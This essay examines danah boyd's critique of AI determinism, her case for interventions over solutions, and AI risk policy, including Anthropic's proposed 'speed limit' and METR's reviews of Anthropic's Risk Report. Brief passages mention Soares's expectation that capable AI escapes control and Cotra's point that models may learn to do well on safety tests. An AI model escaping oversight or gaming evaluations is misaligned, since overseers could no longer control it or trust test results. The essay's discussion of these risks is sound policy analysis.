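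The word "if" makes the warning conditional, which is a problem for calling it deterministic. A doctor who says that an infection will kill you unless you take antibiotics is not a determinist about infections. The sample is also tiny, and people state their views most strongly in manifestos. The study was designed to investigate how the three groups present AI's future as inevitable, so it was poorly suited to finding that one of them doesn't.

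boyd's argument supports a better criticism of MIRI than determinism, namely that the institute offers only one remedy, the global off-switch, and gives little weight to smaller measures. Someone can believe that people are free to choose and still be too sure that only one choice will work. boyd already calls excessive faith in a single fix "solutionism", and that would be a fairer charge against MIRI, though MIRI could answer that some problems do have only one solution.

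### Who gains from the warnings

Even if the warnings aren't deterministic, they might help the AI companies. In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that he worried about rogue AI systems, and asked Congress for a new agency that would issue a limited number of licenses to AI developers. Vertesi and colleagues compare this to the railroad tycoons, who noticed that laws they had helped write could protect them from newcomers. Economists call this regulatory capture. Altman's later conduct doesn't help his case, since he echoed President Biden's order on AI safety and then went along with President Trump's order to remove barriers to the industry.

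Suspicion is reasonable when a company asks for a license that its smaller competitors might not get, but less so when somebody asks for the company's main project to end. Soares wants to shut down the most advanced research, or else lock up the computing hardware it needs. Vertesi and colleagues want critics to pay attention to chips and data centers, and MIRI does so very closely. Investors in AI would surely prefer the paper's own suggestions, which include higher taxes on capital gains, stronger antitrust enforcement and fewer tax loopholes, to a global halt.

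The paper's answer is that critics can help the industry without meaning to, a point boyd had already made in her March 2025 talk. That is possible, and the founding of Anthropic shows that fear of AI can lead to investment in it. But Axios reported that Coxon's resignation led lawmakers, investors and others to ask why anyone was racing to build the technology, and such questions don't obviously help the companies. Showing that the warnings help the companies on balance would require comparing the money they attract with the opposition they create, which the paper doesn't attempt.

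Vertesi and colleagues call biased algorithms and suicides involving chatbots "reprehensible harms", but say that attention to them still gets drawn into the Project of AI. By the same logic, existential risk could be both a very effective distraction and a real danger. They also say that the concentration of power will be with us "whether or not AGI appears". That's a good reason to care about the concentration of power, but it isn't evidence about whether AGI will appear or what it would do.

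The paper goes furthest when it compares the technology with its owners, claiming that emerging networks of power will have the greatest lasting impact on society, rather than "the capabilities of an effective chatbot or sloppy video generator". These examples understate what AI can do. AI models had already won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Soares had shown the headlines to his Harvard audience a month before the paper came out. A model that can break into a hospital's computers is a danger to the hospital regardless of who owns it.

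boyd and her co-authors would probably reply that a handful of firms own the strongest systems and decide who gets to use them. That's true, and it matters. But the firms' position also depends on what the systems can do, as one of the paper's own examples shows. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, threatened the American firms' lead in early 2025 with a model called R1, which cast doubt on their assumption that AI had to be expensive. The paper is interested in how those companies then tried to shut DeepSeek out. They wouldn't have bothered if the model hadn't been any good.

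## Thinking in probabilities and interventions

boyd doesn't think the cure for determinism is to shrug. In the January 2024 essay, boyd calls the view that "any future is possible" "kinda bullshit", because some futures are plainly likelier than others. She proposes asking how a new technology changes the odds, and then acting as a good doctor does, by trying something, checking whether it worked and deciding what to do next.

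### Changing the odds

Her account goes roughly like this:

1. Before a technology arrives, the existing people, institutions and money already make some futures likelier than others.
2. The technology disturbs that arrangement. Some futures become easier to reach and others harder, but none becomes certain.
3. Laws and policies change the odds too, and not always in the way politicians hoped.
4. The size of the change depends on the context. A bridge between two large cities does more than a bridge to nowhere, and chemotherapy that helps one patient may be a bad choice for another.

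Imagine a town with one newspaper. Over the next ten years the paper may keep its reporters, shrink to a skeleton staff or close. Then a cheap AI tool for writing articles comes along, and later the state starts paying part of the wages of local reporters. The odds, which are invented, might change like this:

| | Keeps its reporters | Shrinks | Closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI tool | 50% | 30% | 20% |
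| After the AI tool | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| After the wage subsidy | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The tool halves the chance that the paper keeps its reporters, and the subsidy restores part of that chance, but neither determines the outcome. Even with the subsidy, the paper would close one time in five, so a closure wouldn't prove the subsidy was a mistake.

To check these numbers, you would need many similar towns, since each newspaper will end up in only one of the three futures. You would also need a record of how the papers were doing before the tool arrived and an agreed definition of a skeleton staff. The state could then pay the subsidy in a randomly chosen half of the towns. With 20 papers in each group, you'd expect 8 of the subsidized papers and 5 of the others to keep their reporters, a difference that luck could easily produce. With 100 in each group, 40 against 25 would be fairly good evidence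 that the subsidy helped.

Many questions about AI don't allow such a test. Nobody can run American democracy a hundred times with language models and a hundred times without. Researchers can compare places that adopt a technology at different times, but for a single large event a probability is mostly a judgment. boyd never puts numbers on her own judgments, which makes it hard to check how accurate they are.

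### Interventions instead of solutions

In the March 2025 talk, boyd asks policymakers to stop looking for solutions, which she associates with the technology industry's solutionism, and to think about interventions instead. An intervention is an action meant to make some futures more likely. For example, a doctor who prescribes a drug considers who the patient is, hopes the drug will work, knows it may have side effects, and sees the patient again to find out. boyd adds that people can also intervene on the conditions themselves, so that later interventions are more likely to work.

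boyd admits that this may sound like a game of semantics, but it could change what goes into a law. Legislators who think they have solved a problem have little reason to pay for a follow-up study. If they think they have only intervened, they should fund the study and set a date to look at the law again.

The medical analogy makes intervening in society look somewhat easier than it is. Doctor and patient usually agree on what getting better means, while a newspaper's owner and its reporters may disagree about what counts as an improvement. Patients can also refuse treatment, which people affected by a social intervention may not be able to do. Doctors learn from trials on thousands of earlier patients, whereas boyd asks how to do "this same activity at scale" and leaves the question open.

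Medicine is also stricter than boyd's version of it. Before doctors can prescribe a new drug, its maker normally has to convince a regulator that it is safe and effective, so doctors try, check and revise mostly with drugs that have already passed that test. If AI is like medicine, that is an argument for testing powerful models before release, which many AI risk advocates want. boyd asks how to build "assessment protocols" for new models, but doesn't say whether a model that fails should stay off the market.

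boyd drew a related distinction in an October 2024 post about teenagers, which Techdirt's *The Social Media Moral Panic Is All About Confusing Risks & Harms* quotes at length. Asking whether social media *harms* teenagers, she says, is different from asking whether it can be *risky* for them. "Harm" is a claim about causes, and lawyers use it to find somebody to hold responsible. Risk is something people learn to manage, and even getting out of bed involves some. A city can design safer streets, but somebody still has to teach children to cross them. She would like to see "digital street outreach" as well, so that there are people online who look for teenagers in trouble.

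She points to schools, which responded to bullying by teaching empathy and showing bystanders how to help. She says these programs are making a huge difference. That's a little awkward for her argument against KOSA, the child-safety bill, where she cited bullying as a problem schools hadn't figured out. She could reply that schools have reduced bullying without ending it, which is all she expects of an intervention.

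The distinction between risk and harm gets less useful as the number of people grows. If 20 million teenagers used a feature that gave one in 10,000 of them an eating disorder, it would harm 2,000 teenagers. Each user's risk would be small, but the company could be confident that it was hurting somebody. A short reply to boyd, *Risks and Harms, and Youth and Social Media*, asks why society shouldn't both educate children and pressure platforms. boyd mostly agrees, since she thinks better design is warranted but not enough.

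### The pilot as crumple zone

boyd's main example of a false solution is the rule that a human must supervise an automated system, often called keeping a "human in the loop". It sounds reassuring. But M. C. Elish, who wrote with boyd about the supposed magic of big data, argues that the supervisor often ends up in a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human supervisor absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the machine and its makers, even if the supervisor had little real chance to prevent it.

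boyd contrasts this with Captain Sullenberger's landing on the Hudson, which all 155 people on board survived. In her telling, air traffic controllers instructed Sullenberger to glide to Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey, and told him not to try a water landing. He knowingly broke protocol, and the investigation showed that the controllers' models had missed new construction in New Jersey.

The official record shows less conflict. The controller offered Sullenberger runways at LaGuardia and then at Teterboro, and didn't forbid him to land on the river. US rules also let a captain depart from instructions in an emergency. Accident investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board used simulators to test whether he could have returned to LaGuardia. Pilots who turned at once sometimes made it, but when the test allowed 35 seconds to work out what had happened, the plane crashed. The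 flight is therefore a better example of what a human in the loop needs than of an expert defying a computer's bad advice, because Sullenberger had both the skill to land the plane and the authority to decide where.

boyd also links the practice of having pilots supervise automated planes to a recent increase in accidents, but gives no figures. Over the decades in which autopilots spread, commercial flying became far safer, partly because of better engines, radar and training. Anyone who evaluates the arrangement by its results, as boyd recommends, should count it as mostly a success.

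Her doubts are more convincing about officials who are supposed to override a computer's risk scores but lack the political power to do so. An interventionist could test a rule that gives officials this job by tracking how often they override the scores, how often they are right, and what happens to their careers afterwards.

In the Oxford lecture, boyd drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents. Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are so complex that small failures can combine in ways nobody foresees, and so tightly connected that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. He thought serious accidents in such systems will eventually happen however careful the staff are, and that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding complexity. This supports boyd's doubts that putting a person beside a complicated machine makes it safe. But the theory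 is also rather deterministic, and Perrow concluded that people should abandon nuclear power. Someone who accepted his theory and thought advanced AI was that kind of system would have a reason to ban it.

### When there is no second try

A doctor who loses a patient can treat the next one differently, but nobody would be left to learn from human extinction. If developers release 20 increasingly strong AI systems, and each release has a 2% chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance of getting through all 20 is 0.98^20, or about 67%. That leaves about a 33% chance of disaster, even though each release was very likely to go well. After ten good releases, a researcher might easily conclude that the procedure worked.

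boyd's best reply is that people learn. If they learn enough from each release to cut the risk of the next one by a fifth, the total over 20 releases falls to about 9%. That's a strong argument for evaluation, and AI risk advocates could accept it. But it works only if small failures give warning of the large one, and if the systems don't become dangerous faster than people learn. Soares, who expects a capable enough system to escape control, doubts both.

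boyd could adapt her approach by treating reversible and irreversible steps differently, as doctors do. A surgeon wants more evidence before removing a leg than before prescribing a painkiller. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. boyd doesn't draw this line, and she offers no rule for weighing a small chance of something terrible against a large chance of something good. If a new model had a 98% chance of curing a major disease and a 2% chance of killing everyone, her approach would tell you to watch closely after release. It wouldn't tell you whether to release it.

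The January 2024 essay ends with boyd saying that she has "no clue what's coming down the pike" and wants to start with curiosity. The economist Tyler Cowen had made a similar appeal to uncertainty. He argued that nobody foresaw what the printing press would do, that nobody can foresee what AI will do, and that existential risk is only one distant possibility among many, so "we should take the plunge". In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander replies that this amounts to saying that we have no idea what will happen and therefore it'll be fine. He argues that if astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching, they would have no idea what it was going to do, and nobody would find that comforting. Alexander put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at 33%.

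boyd doesn't commit this fallacy. She never says that things will be fine, and she says outright that the worst case could happen. Her "no clue" does conflict with her own view that some futures are likelier than others, but she is probably just being modest. The trouble with curiosity is that it takes time. While the social scientists are being curious, companies go on building, so starting with curiosity means accepting their pace unless somebody also slows them down.

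Alexander's alternative also has problems. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. But you could be totally uncertain about each of three rival explanations, that the starship's crew are missionaries, that they are traders and that they are scientists, and these can't all have a probability of 50%. He makes much the same point against people who count up scenarios. You can't get a probability from total ignorance, so people have to argue about the evidence on AI.

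### Resilience and speed limits

boyd says that the present moment calls for building "the frameworks of resilience", and doesn't describe them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who made their names criticizing AI hype, have gone further. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. They prefer measures that would help in many different futures, such as better defenses against cyberattacks, protection for whistleblowers and the reporting of AI accidents. They oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because that creates single points of failure.

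This is close to what boyd wants, but Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations are slow to change how they work. Resilience makes sense if institutions have that long to adapt, but it may come too late if AI systems can start improving themselves within a few years. boyd's approach also depends on how quickly AI transforms society, and she doesn't take a position on that.

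Some of the people who worry most about AI also think in terms of interventions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and says people can change the risk. He proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace for the most advanced models generally.

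The speed limit is a waiting period before a company can use a new model to help build the next one. Michael Parekh notes in the newsletter AI: Reset to Zero that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has so far imposed only 14 on itself (Parekh, 2026). The company may lengthen its wait, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed its next model by six weeks and is moving more than 100 staff to safety work.

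A waiting period that grows as people learn more is a good example of what boyd means by an intervention. Its value depends on what evaluators do during the wait and on whether a bad result would stop the company. Two weeks is enough to run a set of tests but probably not to find out how a model behaves over months of use.

Amodei also uses some inevitability rhetoric. He calls a pause in AI development infeasible as well as undesirable, and says that authoritarian states must not build the technology first. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had answered Amodei's first essay on the subject in September. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but insisted that nothing about its future is inevitable and pointed out that Amodei was asking to slow a race he was winning. boyd would presumably also ask who gains from a slower race.

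Some AI risk advocates are unimpressed for a different reason. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that states should stay free to pass stricter laws and that companies should remain liable for harm, but calls even Anthropic's best standards "woefully inadequate". Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic's own racing encourages other companies to race. Both believe people can change the odds, but they disagree about how much careful engineering can achieve.

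### Who is checking

In January 2024, boyd complained that almost nobody was measuring what AI did to society. Jobs were an obvious example, and there are now several attempts to measure the effect on them. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) adds that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think companies are mostly not hiring, rather than laying people off.

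To know what AI did, you need to know what would have happened without it. The comparison is weak because it uses a trend line to estimate that. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The timing also suggests other causes, since April 2023 was only five months after ChatGPT came out, and few employers could have reorganized their offices around it by then.

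The report has better evidence on boyd's old question of how anybody will become a senior lawyer. In industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compares new graduates by how exposed their college majors are to AI. For the most exposed, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. These comparisons are closer to the newspaper experiment, though nobody assigned students to majors at random.

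Researchers will find it harder to count what people gain. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* warns that standard labor statistics can miss the jobs that new technologies create. If so, official figures could record the loss of an old job but miss the new one.

Outsiders have also begun to check AI companies' safety claims. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, but thought Anthropic's evidence fell far short of ruling out the danger with confidence. They had only Anthropic's report to work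 from, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it removed nothing.

Two weeks later METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was based on much better access. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but it thought Anthropic's models from July might already have crossed a threshold the company had set as an early warning. This is useful feedback of the kind boyd asked for, though it came almost four months after the models did.

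Researchers also haven't agreed on how to do these checks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to take control, and that models may simply learn to do well on the tests. Publishing the evidence would help other researchers improve the methods. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't judge which is right.
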